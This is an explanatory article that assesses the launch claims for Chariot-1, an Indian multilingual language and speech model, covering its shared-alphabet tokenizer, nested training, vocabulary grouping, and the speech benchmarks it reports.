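The ministry said that IndicShift needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens (60 percent fewer) on Indian text than "OpenAI's GPT tokeniser". It did not specify which OpenAI tokenizer it meant, which matters because GPT-4's needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-4o's for Hindi and more than four times as many for Kannada, as the table above shows.

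The comparison is probably with GPT-4o's tokenizer, which OpenAI has also used in later models. If it were with GPT-4's, a reduction of at most 2.5 times would still leave Hindi needing about 1.9 times as many tokens as English, and Kannada over 3.5 times as many. IndicShift would then be worse than GPT-4o's tokenizer on nine of the ten languages and about equal on Odia, and a company would be unlikely to make that the focus of a launch.

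The claimed saving of up to 2.5-fold is believable against GPT-4o's tokenizer, but it is less impressive than it sounds because it is a maximum. The same saving on Hindi would mean that Hindi needed only 0.63 tokens for every token of English, and none of the tokenizers that Arimbur and colleagues tested gets below 1.14. The maximum almost certainly comes from a language that GPT-4o handles badly, most likely Odia. IndicShift would then bring Odia down to about twice the English count, while Sarvam-30B, which has no reported shared alphabet, already needs only 1.43 times the English count for Odia.

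Most users would save much less. On the eight languages other than Punjabi and Odia, Sarvam-30B's tokenizer uses 15 to 29 percent fewer tokens than GPT-4o's. If IndicShift is about as good, Hindi speakers can expect to save around a sixth.

The ministry also reported 5 to 8 percent better performance on Indian languages for the same amount of computation, with no loss in English or code. This claim is harder to assess because the statement doesn't define performance. If a model gets 50 percent of test questions right, a 5 percent improvement could mean 52.5 percent or 55 percent. The figure might instead measure how well the model predicts text. Comparing tokenizers that way is only fair if the score is per byte or per character. Long tokens are harder to predict than short ones, so a per-token score penalises a tokenizer that splits the same text into fewer tokens.

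The baseline matters just as much, because any tokenizer that needs fewer tokens lets a model see more Indian text for the same computation, whether or not the scripts share letters. To show that the shared alphabet itself helps, Chariot would have to train two models on the same data with vocabularies of the same size, one with IndicShift and one with separate scripts. If the 5 to 8 percent gain comes from a comparison like that, it is a strong result. If the baseline used OpenAI's tokenizer, much of the gain might come from having a vocabulary suited to Indian text.

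Chakravarthi and colleagues in 2019 and Muller and colleagues in 2021 found that rewriting languages in another script improved results, but Alabi and colleagues in 2022 got less clear results. AI4Bharat, the Indian research group behind the translation model IndicTrans2, used the idea in 2023. It wrote most of the 22 scheduled languages in Devanagari so that they could share vocabulary, but left text in the Perso-Arabic, Ol Chiki and Meitei scripts unchanged. *Praxy Voice*, a speech system from 2026, converts Telugu and Tamil into Latin letters with accents because the foreign speech model it uses can't process either script. According to *Praxy Voice* (2026), the conversion loses no information, so it is useful even if the languages gain nothing from each other.

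Arimbur and colleagues found that Mizo, a language of north-east India, needs 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English on every tokenizer they tested, even though it is written in Latin letters. Sharing letters with English doesn't help much when the words are different and there is little Mizo text to learn from. The researchers also compared text in Indian scripts with the same text in Latin letters. The Latin version took less than half as many tokens on GPT-4's tokenizer for most languages, about as many on GPT-4o's, and 9 to 37 percent more on Sarvam-30B's for ten of the 11 Indian languages in the test.

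These tokenizers had not learned from large amounts of Indian text in Latin letters, as IndicShift's presumably did from text in shared letters, so the comparison isn't quite fair to Chariot. Still, the better a tokenizer already handles the separate scripts, the less room there is for a shared alphabet to improve on it. IndicShift should matter most for languages with little text of their own but a close relative that has plenty, as Assamese has in Bengali. (Those two already share a script, which rather spoils the example, but Odia and Punjabi are in a similar position.)

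### The alternative: a bigger vocabulary

Soket AI kept the scripts separate and gave EKA-1 a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, learned from Indian languages, English, code and mathematics together. It used a method called unigram, which works in the opposite direction from BPE. Unigram starts with far too many pieces, estimates each one's probability, and repeatedly removes those whose removal least reduces the probability of the text. To split a word, the tokenizer picks the most probable combination of the remaining pieces.

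Soket AI trained more than 200 candidate tokenizers and compared their fertility on text they had not been trained on. On the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, the winner uses 5 percent fewer tokens than Sarvam-105B's tokenizer and 69 percent fewer than that of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its fertility is within about 3 percent of the best open tokenizer's on English and within 5 percent on code.

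Shravan's measurements make EKA-1's claimed 69 percent saving over Qwen3 plausible. On Hindi, Qwen3 uses 4.75 tokens per word, while Sarvam-30B, which has the same tokenizer as Sarvam-105B, uses 1.39. That is a saving of 71 percent, and on Kannada the saving is 78 percent. If EKA-1's tokenizer is slightly better than Sarvam's, 69 percent is, if anything, low. The claimed 5 percent lead over Sarvam is more interesting, and anyone can test it because Soket AI has released the tokenizer.

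A large vocabulary takes up memory because the model stores a list of numbers for every token. If each list has 1,024 numbers, 256,000 tokens need about 262 million parameters. That is about 1% of EKA-1's 26.3 billion parameters, but it would be over a third of the smallest Chariot-1. A shared alphabet is therefore more useful for a small model. Chariot has also developed a technique called Mixture of Vocabularies to reduce this memory use.

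Shravan's BrahmicTokenizer is a compromise that takes fewer resources. He cut the vocabulary of GPT-4o's tokenizer from 200,019 tokens to 131,072, largely by removing scripts such as Chinese and Arabic. His paper lists only 38,345 of the roughly 69,000 tokens he cut. He then replaced 2,372 tokens that were almost never used with pieces of Indian words. On a large collection of Indian text, BrahmicTokenizer needs 26.7 percent fewer tokens than Mistral's tokenizer, but GPT-4o's tokenizer already had most of this advantage. Hindi stays at 1.64 tokens per word, and Tamil only improves from 3.15 to 3.12. Odia, which received more of the new tokens than any other language, improves much more, from 6.79 to 4.13.

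MUTANT-Indic, from the Indian company Krutrim AI, instead learns its whole vocabulary from scratch and, as *IndicSuperTokenizer* (2025) describes, allows a single token to cover several words. Its makers report an average fertility 39.5 percent better than that of Meta's Llama 4 and 18 percent better than that of Sutra, an earlier multilingual model. Neither Shravan nor Arimbur and colleagues could test it, because the tokenizer wasn't available to download.

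Specialising in Indian languages makes a tokenizer less efficient on other text. Indian scripts take up 73 percent of Sarvam-1's small vocabulary, and it needs 16 percent more tokens than BrahmicTokenizer for English and roughly 26 to 33 percent more for code and mathematics. For Urdu, which its vocabulary covers poorly, Sarvam-1 needs 7.4 times as many tokens as for English, far more than GPT-4o.

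### Why fewer tokens don't guarantee a better model

A tokenizer could get an excellent fertility score by making every common phrase a single token. Each token would then appear less often in training, so the model would learn less about it. The model would also have trouble recognising that two tokens contain the same word. And because a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, it does less computation on a sentence split into fewer tokens.

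Good tokens would also follow the structure of words, for example by separating a Marathi noun from its case ending. Arimbur and colleagues compared where tokenizers cut words with an expert-edited list of word parts in Hindi and Marathi. Even with the best tokenizer, Sarvam-30B's, only 34 percent of the cuts inside words fell between meaningful parts. In Hindi, GPT-4's tokenizer did no better than cutting after every character.

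The most direct evidence comes from Ali and colleagues, who trained 24 language models and found that fertility doesn't reliably predict model performance. The documentation for *indictok 256k*, another tokenizer for Indian languages, cites this result and does not claim that the tokenizer's fertility scores predict quality.

Soket AI's results fit this. EKA-1 has the lowest token count on Indian languages of the open tokenizers the company tested. But it came fourth of eight models on MILU, a test of knowledge in Indian languages, with 49.9 percent against 69.6 percent for Google's Gemma 4. Sarvam-30B, whose tokenizer had one of the next-lowest counts, came seventh. The models also differ in their data and training, so these scores don't show that EKA-1's tokenizer was a mistake. It reduces the computing needed to process Indian text, regardless of what the model has learned from that text.

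## How does Chariot train three models at once and handle a large vocabulary?

IndicShift shortens Indian text, while Chariot's other two announced methods, Nested Training and Mixture of Vocabularies, reduce the compute needed to train on each token. Nested Training produces all three sizes of Chariot-1 in a single run. IANS, citing the ministry's statement, reports that this is 62 percent faster than training them separately. Mixture of Vocabularies divides the vocabulary into 11 groups and scores only the relevant one, which makes training 38 percent faster, according to Faisal.

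The accounts of the launch describe each method in a sentence or two and mention no technical paper. Both methods closely resemble techniques that other researchers have published, so they probably work in a similar way, but Chariot may have done something different.

Chariot's launch figures also leave out most of the language model's architecture, including the number of layers and experts and the size of the vocabulary, as well as the amount of training text. The model is an unusually dense mixture of experts, with about 37 percent of its parameters (4 of 10.7 billion) active for each token, compared with 14 percent for EKA-1.

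### How a small model can sit inside a large one

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Most of a layer's parameters are in its feed-forward block, which contains thousands of simple units called neurons. The block's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

Here aⱼ is how strongly neuron j responds to the input, and wⱼ is a list of numbers that the neuron has learned. Because the output is a sum, a developer can delete the last three quarters of the neurons and still get an output of the right shape. In an ordinary model that output would be bad, because training makes the predictions depend on all the neurons together. Nested training avoids this by also training the first quarter of the neurons to predict well by themselves. The developer can then extract the small model from the large one and release it separately.

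Yu and colleagues did this for image recognition in 2018 with slimmable networks. Language model developers usually cite MatFormer, a 2023 version by Devvrit and colleagues named after Russian matryoshka dolls. They trained a language model of 850 million parameters and extracted smaller ones from it, down to 582 million, which did slightly better than models of the same sizes trained separately. Google used the method in 2025 for Gemma 3n, a phone model in which a version with an effective size of 2 billion parameters sits inside one of 4 billion. Later that year, Nvidia's Nemotron Elastic put models of 9 and 6 billion parameters inside one of 12 billion.

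A mixture-of-experts model can be cut down much further. In many such models, each layer has a part that every token passes through, alongside the experts that the router chooses from. Removing all the optional experts leaves a small dense model.

Chariot-1's sizes fit this idea surprisingly well. Suppose the 1.7-billion-parameter model is the part that every token uses. The experts then hold the other 9 billion parameters. If the router picks a quarter of them, for instance two experts out of eight, the number of active parameters is

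1.7 + 9 ÷ 4 = 3.95 billion

which rounds to the 4 billion that Faisal reports. The 745-million-parameter model would be a further cut, with narrower layers or fewer of them. Other designs could produce the same sizes, so this is only a guess, but Chariot could settle the matter by publishing the number of experts.

### Three ways to combine the losses

Training reduces a model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With three nested models there are three losses, and the obvious solution is to add them up with weights:

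L = α × L(large) + β × L(medium) + γ × L(small)

Training then adjusts the parameters that all three models share for all three losses at once. A large γ favours the phone model at the expense of the others. But every token has to go through each of the three models, so this method takes about as much computation as three separate runs.

MatFormer instead picks one size at random at each step and reduces only that model's loss. This takes much less computation per step, but each size directly processes only part of the text, and steps spent on the smaller models don't update the parameters that only the large model uses.

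A third option is to make the small models the first layers of the large one. The text goes through the layers once, and the software reads off a prediction at two early exits as well as at the end. This gives three losses with little more computation than the largest model needs alone, because the only extra work is at the exits. The drawback is that the early layers, which normally prepare material for later layers, must also produce finished predictions.

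Developers can add distillation to any of these, which means training the small models to match the large model's probabilities for all tokens as well as predict the actual next token.

### Does the 62 percent add up?

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so active parameters are a reasonable measure of cost. If the two small models are dense, and all three models train on the same text, separate runs cost

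4 + 1.7 + 0.745 = 6.445 units

The nested run still has to train the largest model, which takes 4 units. If training the small models added nothing to that, the nested run would be 6.445 ÷ 4 = 1.61 times as fast, a gain of 61 percent. The reported gain is slightly above this limit. Rounding easily explains the excess, since the limit would be 61.9 percent if the largest model had 3.95 billion active parameters.

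| Method | Cost per token | Gain over separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every token goes through all three models | 6.445 | None |
| Each step trains one size, with equal chances | 2.15 on average | 200 percent, but each size sees a third of the text |
| Small models are the first layers of the large one | A little over 4 | A little under 61 percent |
| Small models cost nothing | 4 | 61 percent |

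A measured gain this close to the limit would be remarkable. Mixtures of experts usually run less efficiently than dense models, because the chips have to send tokens back and forth between experts. If that made the large model take 20 percent longer per operation, the limit would fall to 51 percent. Most likely, somebody calculated the 62 percent rather than measured it, dividing the compute for three runs by the compute for one and leaving out the overhead. Early exits could also produce a gain close to 62 percent.

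Random picking could also reach a 62 percent gain, but only if Chariot stopped the run when each size had directly processed about 62 percent of the text it would have processed in its own run (1 ÷ 1.62 = 0.62). The whole gain would then come from training each model on less text, in the hope that the shared parameters make up for it.

The figure suggests that the small models are dense. If only half their parameters were active, separate runs would take 5.2 units and the limit would be about 31 percent.

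The phrase "62 per cent faster" in ANI's report on webindia123 might also mean that the nested run takes 62 percent less time, which would make it 2.6 times as fast. That is impossible if all the models train on the same amount of text, but possible if the separate small models would have trained on about 2.7 times as much text as the large one. Developers often train small models on extra text because it improves them without making them more expensive to run. But in that case the nested small models would not have trained on the extra text, so the comparison would be unfair.

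Training one large model and shrinking it also takes less compute than three full runs. In 2024 Nvidia researchers trained a model of 15 billion parameters, cut it down to 8 and 4 billion, and used distillation to restore the smaller models' performance. This took up to 40 times fewer tokens per model than training from scratch. At the same rate, Chariot could have trained only the 10.7-billion-parameter model and derived the other two for about 0.13 units, including the compute the large model needs to supply the targets. The gain over separate runs would be 56 percent. Cutting 10.7 billion parameters down to 745 million is much more drastic than Nvidia's cuts, so restoring performance might well take longer. Still, most of the advertised saving is available without nesting.

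### What the smaller models may lose

According to IANS, the ministry reported only speed results for Nested Training, but whether the method was worthwhile depends just as much on how good the models are.

The published precedents are encouraging but cover a much narrower range of sizes. MatFormer's largest language model was about one and a half times the size of its smallest, and in Gemma 3n and Nemotron Elastic the ratio is about two. Chariot-1's largest model has 14 times as many parameters as its smallest and more than five times as many active ones. The further apart the sizes are, the more they differ in what works best for the shared parameters. A model of 745 million parameters has to use them for the most common patterns in the text, while a large model can use the same parameters as a foundation for rarer ones. The shared parameters have to be a compromise, and the loss weights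 (or the chances of picking each size) determine which sizes perform worse as a result.

Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. Chariot can fine-tune each model separately, which takes three jobs and ends the parameter sharing, or fine-tune them together and have to find the right compromise again.

Besides affecting training speed, nesting can help the large model generate text faster through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Models that share parameters tend to predict the same tokens, so the large model accepts more of the draft. This use does not appear in the launch accounts, but it would suit a server that has both models in memory.

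The most useful test would be to train the 745-million-parameter model normally on the same text and compare it with the nested version. This training run would cost less than a fifth as much as training the largest model. If the nested model came out even slightly ahead, as MatFormer's did, that would be more impressive than the 62 percent.

### Scoring one group of tokens at a time

Mixture of Vocabularies deals with the last step in a language model, the output layer. After all the other layers, the model has a list of d numbers, h, that represents its prediction. The number d is the model's width. The output layer stores another list of d numbers, wᵥ, for every token v in the vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the token's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

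p(v) = exp(wᵥ · h) ÷ sum of exp(wᵤ · h) over all tokens u

With V tokens in the vocabulary, the output layer has d × V parameters, and the model uses all of them for every token it predicts. Recent models have large vocabularies. *The Vocabulary Tax* (Singkul, 2026) lists 262,144 tokens for Google's recent Gemma models and 151,936 for Qwen, and Soket AI chose about 256,000 for EKA-1. At a width d of 2,048, a vocabulary of 256,000 gives the output layer 524 million parameters. That would be about an eighth of the largest Chariot-1's active parameters, and a larger share in the two smaller models.

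Most of this work looks wasteful. Halfway through a Tamil sentence, the model computes scores for thousands of Gujarati and Punjabi tokens that have almost no chance of coming next. The classic remedy is to sort the tokens into groups and predict in two steps:

p(token) = p(group) × p(token given the group)

Suppose the model gives the Hindi group a probability of 0.9 and, within that group, gives the word है ("is") a probability of 0.3. The probability of है is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. During training, the text supplies the right token and therefore its group, so the software only has to compute scores for the 11 groups and the tokens in the right group. With a vocabulary of 256,000 split into equal groups, that is 11 + 23,273 = 23,284 scores, about one eleventh as many. The calculation is exact, because the probabilities of all the tokens still add up to 1.

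Goodman used such classes to speed up language models in 2001. Morin and Bengio took the idea further in 2005 with hierarchical softmax, in which a tree of yes-or-no choices leads to each word, so a vocabulary of 256,000 takes only about 18 choices. Developers of large models mostly went back to scoring the whole vocabulary, because modern chips handle one big multiplication better than many small, irregular ones, and because the output layer became a small share of the computation as the rest of the model grew. Large multilingual vocabularies and small phone models have made that share significant again.

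Chariot uses 11 groups, far fewer than the number that would minimise the scores. The total, G + V ÷ G, is smallest when G is the square root of V, which for a vocabulary of 256,000 means about 506 groups and 1,012 scores. The choice of 11 suggests one group per language, since Chariot-1 covers English and ten Indian languages, though the vocabulary also needs tokens for code, and perhaps for sound, given that Chariot describes a common backbone for text and speech.

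Having one group per language is also hard to combine with IndicShift, which lets related languages share tokens. Either each language's group needs a copy of a shared token, which gives up much of the saving in vocabulary, or one language has to use the token from the other's group. With copies, the choice of group would also determine the script, so IndicShift would not need separate script markers. Chariot may have found a neater solution, such as one group for everything the Indian languages share.

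*MoTo* (November 2026) describes a related method that gives each language its own tokenizer, usually with 8,000 tokens, chosen by a label on the text. This stops a language with a lot of training text from crowding the others out of the vocabulary. However, the output layer covers the combined vocabulary of all the tokenizers, so eleven languages would need up to 88,000 scores per token. With Chariot's grouping, a developer could give every language a large vocabulary and compute scores for only one vocabulary at a time.

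This saves computation but not storage, because the full Chariot-1 has to keep every group in case someone needs it. A phone that only handles Hindi and English could leave out the other groups if they are divided by language or script. Singkul found that a version of Gemma 4 for phones stores 1.93 gigabytes of vocabulary data that Thai and English text can never use, and that removing such data by writing system does not change how the remaining text is tokenized.

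### How much work a 38 percent gain requires

ANI and Faisal both report the 38 percent gain in training speed without giving a baseline. A gain of that size cuts training time to 1 ÷ 1.38 = 72.5 percent of the original, a reduction of 27.5 percent. The output layer must therefore have taken at least 27.5 percent of training time beforehand, even if the method eliminated all of that layer's computation.

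With 11 equal groups, the method removes at most ten elevenths of the layer's work, which raises the minimum to 27.5 × 11 ÷ 10 = 30.3 percent. The table converts this into a vocabulary size for each Chariot-1 model. The conversion assumes that time scales with active parameters and that each model uses one embedding table for both reading and writing tokens, as many small models do. The widths are guesses based on other models of similar size.

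| Chariot-1 model | Output layer needed for a 38 percent gain | Assumed width | Vocabulary needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 billion (4 billion active) | 1.21 billion parameters | 2,048 | 592,000 |
| 10.7 billion (4 billion active) | 1.21 billion parameters | 4,096 | 296,000 |
| 1.7 billion | 515 million parameters | 2,048 | 251,000 |
| 745 million | 226 million parameters | 1,024 | 220,000 |

For a 38 percent gain, the two small models need vocabularies of an ordinary modern size, while the largest needs one bigger than Gemma's, even at the generous width of 4,096. The figure is therefore quite believable for a small model, and Chariot may well have measured it in a small experiment, as developers usually do before an expensive run. It is harder to believe for the largest model, unless Chariot chose an enormous vocabulary.

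The gain is even harder to achieve if the groups are unequal. Suppose English and code have 40 percent of the vocabulary but supply 70 percent of the training tokens, while the other ten groups share the rest equally. The average token then needs about 30 percent of the scores, rather than 9 percent. To deliver the same gain, the method would have had to start from an output layer that took up 39 percent of training time.

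Chariot could speed up training by more than the count of operations suggests, because using less memory allows larger batches. Training software often stores every score until it has computed the adjustments. For a passage of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, that takes 4.2 gigabytes at four bytes per score, compared with about 0.4 gigabytes for one group. But in 2024 Apple researchers published a way to compute the exact loss without storing the full set of scores. If Chariot's baseline did not use something similar, part of the 38 percent was available without changing the model.

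The table suggests that the vocabulary method saves a much larger share of the work in the small models. Multiplying the two gains to get an overall speedup of 1.62 × 1.38 = 2.2 times would be right only if that share were the same in all three models.

### Text that mixes languages

Indian text usually mixes languages. A Hindi message may include "WhatsApp" or "meeting" in Latin letters, and a technical document may switch languages every few words. How well Mixture of Vocabularies handles this depends on whether Chariot chooses the group once per document or for every token.

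Choosing once per document is fastest, because a chip can process a whole batch of Tamil with one small table. But the model then can't write anything that is missing from the Tamil group. Singkul's measurements for Thai give an idea of how often this would happen. A vocabulary restricted to Thai, without Latin pieces, lost between 3.5 and 6.6 percent of the tokens in ordinary Thai text, mainly because names, code and loanwords often appear in Latin letters. A developer could copy the Latin letters, the most common English pieces, digits and punctuation into every group. Copying 1,000 tokens into ten more groups would add a manageable 10,000 to the vocabulary.

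Mixed text causes no difficulty in principle if the model chooses a group for every token. In the middle of a Hindi sentence, the model can give the English group a probability of 10 percent, just as an ordinary model would spread 10 percent over its English tokens. But training gets slower because the software must sort the tokens in each batch by group before scoring them.

When generating text, software that picks the most probable group and then the most probable token within it can miss the most probable token overall. Suppose the Hindi group has a probability of 0.55 and its best token has a probability of 0.1 within the group, while the English group has 0.45 and its best token 0.8. The software would pick the Hindi token, although its overall probability is 0.055, against 0.36 for the English token. To find the most probable token, the software has to check every group whose probability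 exceeds that of the best token found so far. This usually means checking one or two groups, but more at points where a speaker might switch languages. Picking the group and then the token at random, in proportion to their probabilities, avoids the error.

As Arimbur and colleagues point out, Hinglish typed entirely in Latin letters reuses pieces of English words, so groups based on script would keep the whole message in one group and never need to switch. Groups based on language would have to treat *kal* ("yesterday" or "tomorrow") as Hindi and "meeting" as English, although both are in the same alphabet. Chariot-1 could also handle such text inefficiently if Chariot built its Hindi group only from text in Devanagari. In tests by Arimbur and colleagues, Sarvam-1's tokenizer was the most efficient on Devanagari and the least efficient on Hindi in Latin letters.

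## How does Chariot-1 speak and transcribe, and how well?

Chariot-1 speaks English, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu, according to IANS. Speech may well be the company's main strength. Krishnan called Chariot-1 "this text-to-speech model" at the launch, according to ANI's report on webindia123, and the only benchmark the report names is for speech.

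### How a language model can produce sound

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, typically 24,000 for each second of speech. A language model writes one token at a time, so producing these numbers one by one would be far too slow. Developers get around this with an audio codec, a separate neural network that compresses sound. Its encoder cuts the recording into short frames, often 50 a second, and summarises each frame as a list of numbers, z. It then finds the closest entry in a fixed codebook:

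k = the j for which the distance between z and cⱼ is smallest

Here cⱼ is entry number j in the codebook, and k becomes the frame's audio token. The codebook has 65,536 entries, so each token carries 16 bits and a second of speech takes 50 × 16 = 800 bits. A second of the original recording took 24,000 × 16 = 384,000 bits. The codec's decoder learns to turn the tokens back into a recording that sounds like the original.

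The developer then adds the audio tokens to the model's vocabulary, and the model learns to predict them just as it predicts pieces of words. One model can then do three jobs:

| Task | The model reads | The model writes | The codec's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | Text tokens | Text tokens | None |
| Text-to-speech | Text tokens | Audio tokens | Decoder turns the tokens into sound |
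| Speech recognition | Audio tokens | Text tokens | Encoder turns the sound into tokens |

Producing a minute of speech this way takes 3,000 audio tokens, against a few hundred tokens for the same words in writing. The voice stutters if the model generates fewer than 50 tokens a second. To keep up, the largest Chariot-1, with 4 billion active parameters stored at two bytes each, would have to read 400 gigabytes a second from memory. A data-centre GPU can do that, but a phone can't. The 745-million-parameter model would need about 75 gigabytes a second, which is roughly the limit of a good phone, so a Chariot-1 voice on a phone would probably have to use a compressed version of the smallest model.

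The same design makes voice cloning easy. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system from the company Inworld that takes a short reference clip, its transcript and the new text. The model continues the clip's audio tokens, producing the new speech in the clip's voice and, to some extent, its mood. The launch accounts do not mention cloning for Chariot-1, but Bhooshan knows the technique's commercial uses because he previously ran Gan AI, which made personalised video and speech.

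It is unclear how much of this applies to Chariot-1. Sarthi confirmed to ANI that a single architecture handles all three jobs, and added that "one model is enough to do 20 things". But neither ANI nor Faisal mentions audio tokens, a codec or a decoder, or says whether the three functions share parameters or only a design. If they share parameters, a device could store one model for everything, and what the model learned from text might help it pronounce ambiguous words. Otherwise, each function would need its own parameters in memory.

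Chariot probably uses audio tokens to generate speech, but it is less certain that it uses them to recognise speech. Rounding each frame to a codebook entry loses detail that can separate similar sounds, so many recognisers give the language model the unrounded lists of numbers instead. Others are designed specifically for transcription, such as *Indic-Transcribe-core*, which covers 25 languages and pairs an 811-million-parameter network that processes the audio with a 419-million-parameter one that writes the text.

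### What the 97 percent measures

A text-to-speech system has to work out how to say anything that isn't an ordinary word, such as a number, date, price or abbreviation. Chariot calls this step verbalisation. For example, an Indian listener expects a reminder to pay "₹1,50,000 by 03/04" to be read as "one lakh fifty thousand rupees by the third of April". A system that uses the American date order may say "by March fourth", which gives the customer a deadline a month too early. Hindi is harder still, because the natural reading of the amount is *derh lakh*, "one and a half lakh", and the numbers up to 99 are so irregular that learners have to memorise almost every one.

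Chariot-1 scored over 97 percent for verbalisation on the Async TTS Pronunciation Benchmark, which has 1,029 sentences with 2,251 non-standard items in 42 categories, according to Faisal. Async, formerly Podcastle, is itself a seller of text-to-speech. Its own model came first of the four commercial models it compared, as Async (2025) announced at the benchmark's launch. (The year is probably a slip for 2026, since the announcement cites market figures for 2026.)

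The benchmark almost certainly covers only English. All the examples in Async's *How Accurately Do Commercial Streaming Text-To-Speech Models Pronounce Non-Standard Text?* are in English, with American dates and dollar prices, and the launch announcement mentions other languages only as a future expansion. The 97 percent result is therefore no evidence of how well Chariot-1 speaks Hindi or Odia, or of whether it uses "lakh" correctly when reading numbers.

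Chariot-1's 97 percent score for English looks good, but its meaning depends on which measure Chariot used. For each model, Async publishes unit accuracy, which is the share of individual items read correctly, and sentence accuracy, which is the share of sentences with every item read correctly. It isn't clear from the launch accounts which one Chariot reported. If 97 percent is unit accuracy, Chariot-1 misread up to about 67 items. With an average of 2.2 items per sentence and errors spread at random, it would have read about 93 or 94 percent of sentences entirely correctly. If 97 percent is sentence accuracy, it failed on at most 31 sentences, and its unit accuracy could be as high as 98.6 percent.

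Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marks each recording by transcribing it and checking every item against a rulebook. Async had linguists review about 300 of these judgments, and they agreed with 97.4 percent. The disagreements came from three sentences, and in all three Gemini rejected readings that the linguists accepted, such as "two hundred twelve" for the telephone area code 212. Some of Chariot-1's few errors may therefore be acceptable readings, and a gap of a point or two between two leading systems means very little.

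Comparing Chariot-1 with the four models on Async's page also requires the same test conditions. Async sent raw text through each company's streaming connection, where the voice has to start within milliseconds, so no other program has time to rewrite "$4.99" as words first. If Chariot let a program clean up the text, its task was much easier. The judge has also changed, since the launch announcement names the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Async's page gives 31 categories, while Faisal has 42. The simplest explanation is that the data has 42 labels and Async leaves out the rare ones, just as its results by category leave out those with fewer than 30 items, but it may have revised the test.

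Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a more neutral pronunciation test, in which human reviewers hear the clips in random order without the models' names. It uses a single US English voice, so it doesn't cover Indian languages either. The closest test for those is the blind listening study that Sarvam AI's Bulbul V3 won with over 20,000 votes, according to Free Press Journal's *Proud Moment For India*. Votes like these measure which voice people prefer, and a voice people like can still misread a price. Chariot could fill the gap by translating the benchmark's categories into its ten Indian languages and publishing the recordings, as Async does for English.

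### Chariot-1-ASR Realtime

Chariot claimed in an October release, published in Odisha Diary, that its speech recogniser beats Google, ElevenLabs and other global rivals on the ten most spoken Indian languages. These may not be the ten that Chariot-1 speaks. Urdu ranked seventh and Punjabi eleventh in the 2011 census, so either the recogniser covers Urdu or the headline is slightly imprecise.

The bolder claim is that Chariot's recogniser, which transcribes while the speaker is still talking, was more accurate than systems that process the full recording first. Those systems have an advantage because they can use later words to resolve ambiguous ones. In fast Hindi speech, for example, *ki* ("that") and *kī* ("of") sound nearly the same, and the next few words usually settle which one it was. A real-time system has to wait for those words or guess. When Meta released its own real-time recogniser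 in September, it said that waiting longer improves accuracy but increases the delay, and that its model adjusts the wait for each word, according to Prokerala's *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages* (2026). An accuracy figure for a real-time system therefore needs to be reported with the delay, since a two-second lag may be fine for subtitles but frustrating on a phone call.

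The headline and summary of Chariot's release give a ranking, not error rates. Developers normally report the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "send five hundred rupees to Ravi today" and the system writes "send nine hundred rupees Ravi today", it has replaced one word and dropped another, so the WER is 2 ÷ 7, or 29 percent. WER counts both errors equally, although only the first changes the amount of money sent.

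Error rates on real Indian speech are high. Sarvam AI's *Introducing Saaras V3* reports an error rate of about 22 percent for the company's June 2025 model on 11 languages in the IndicVoices test set, and describes that as better than competing frontier models. Even a recogniser that outperforms every rival on such speech could therefore get one word in six wrong.

Part of the 22 percent may come from spelling, though. Hindi speakers use many English words, and a transcriber can write "use" in Latin letters or as यूज. Josh Talks' *Benchmark Report* gives the example of a 37-word sentence in which a speaker complains about people who use permanent colours and sprays. Seven of the words are English: "use" three times, "colour" twice, "spray" and "skin". If the correct transcript has them in Devanagari and a recogniser writes them in Latin letters, its WER is 7 ÷ 37, or 19 percent, even if it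 recognises every word correctly.

A company can benefit from this, even by accident, by scoring every model against transcripts in its own model's style. Numbers cause the same problem, because "500" and "five hundred" don't match. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Audio* addresses this by testing the company's model and two foreign ones separately on three styles of transcript, one of them for mixed languages. Chariot's ranking would be more convincing with a similar breakdown.

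Several companies already claim to lead in this field. Business Today (2026) reported in February that Sarvam AI was promising better accuracy than OpenAI's and Google's models. In June Gnani.ai claimed better accuracy than both Sarvam AI and ElevenLabs (Business Today, *Gnani AI launches Prisma v2.5, claims better accuracy than Sarvam, ElevenLabs*, 2026). In September Meta said it ranked first on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for real-time recognition. These claims can all be true, since each company picked its own test and rivals. The headline of Chariot's release names only foreign competitors, but Sarvam AI and Gnani.ai are probably its strongest competitors on Indian speech.

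The best available outside test of transcription is Voice of India, a benchmark by AI4Bharat, IIT Madras and the media company Josh Talks. It covers 15 Indian languages and, according to Josh Talks (2026), more than 1,200 districts. (India has only about 800, so the total presumably counts a district once for each language recorded there.) For scoring, it stores every acceptable spelling of each word and compares the recogniser's output with the closest combination, so "use" and यूज both count as correct. According to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), the partners expanded it in August into a platform that also assesses language models, document processing and legal reasoning. The benchmark is not completely independent of the industry, since Pratyush Kumar co-founded both Sarvam AI and AI4Bharat, but it is much better than a company's own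 test. *Indic-Transcribe-core* comes with its Voice of India scores, and Chariot could publish the same.

### Dialects and bad phone lines

A good score in Hindi may not carry over to the related languages and dialects that many people in northern India speak at home. *Dialect Matters* (2026) tested this for varieties written in Devanagari, including Garhwali, from the Himalayan state of Uttarakhand. Training a recogniser further on other dialects often helped more than relying on a closely related standard language with plenty of data. The researchers also measured how strongly recognisers are biased towards the languages they were first trained on. This bias is easy to miss, because a transcript that replaces a Garhwali word with a Hindi one still looks fluent. All ten of Chariot-1's Indian languages are major standard ones, so a farmer in Uttarakhand may get much worse results than the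 ranking suggests.

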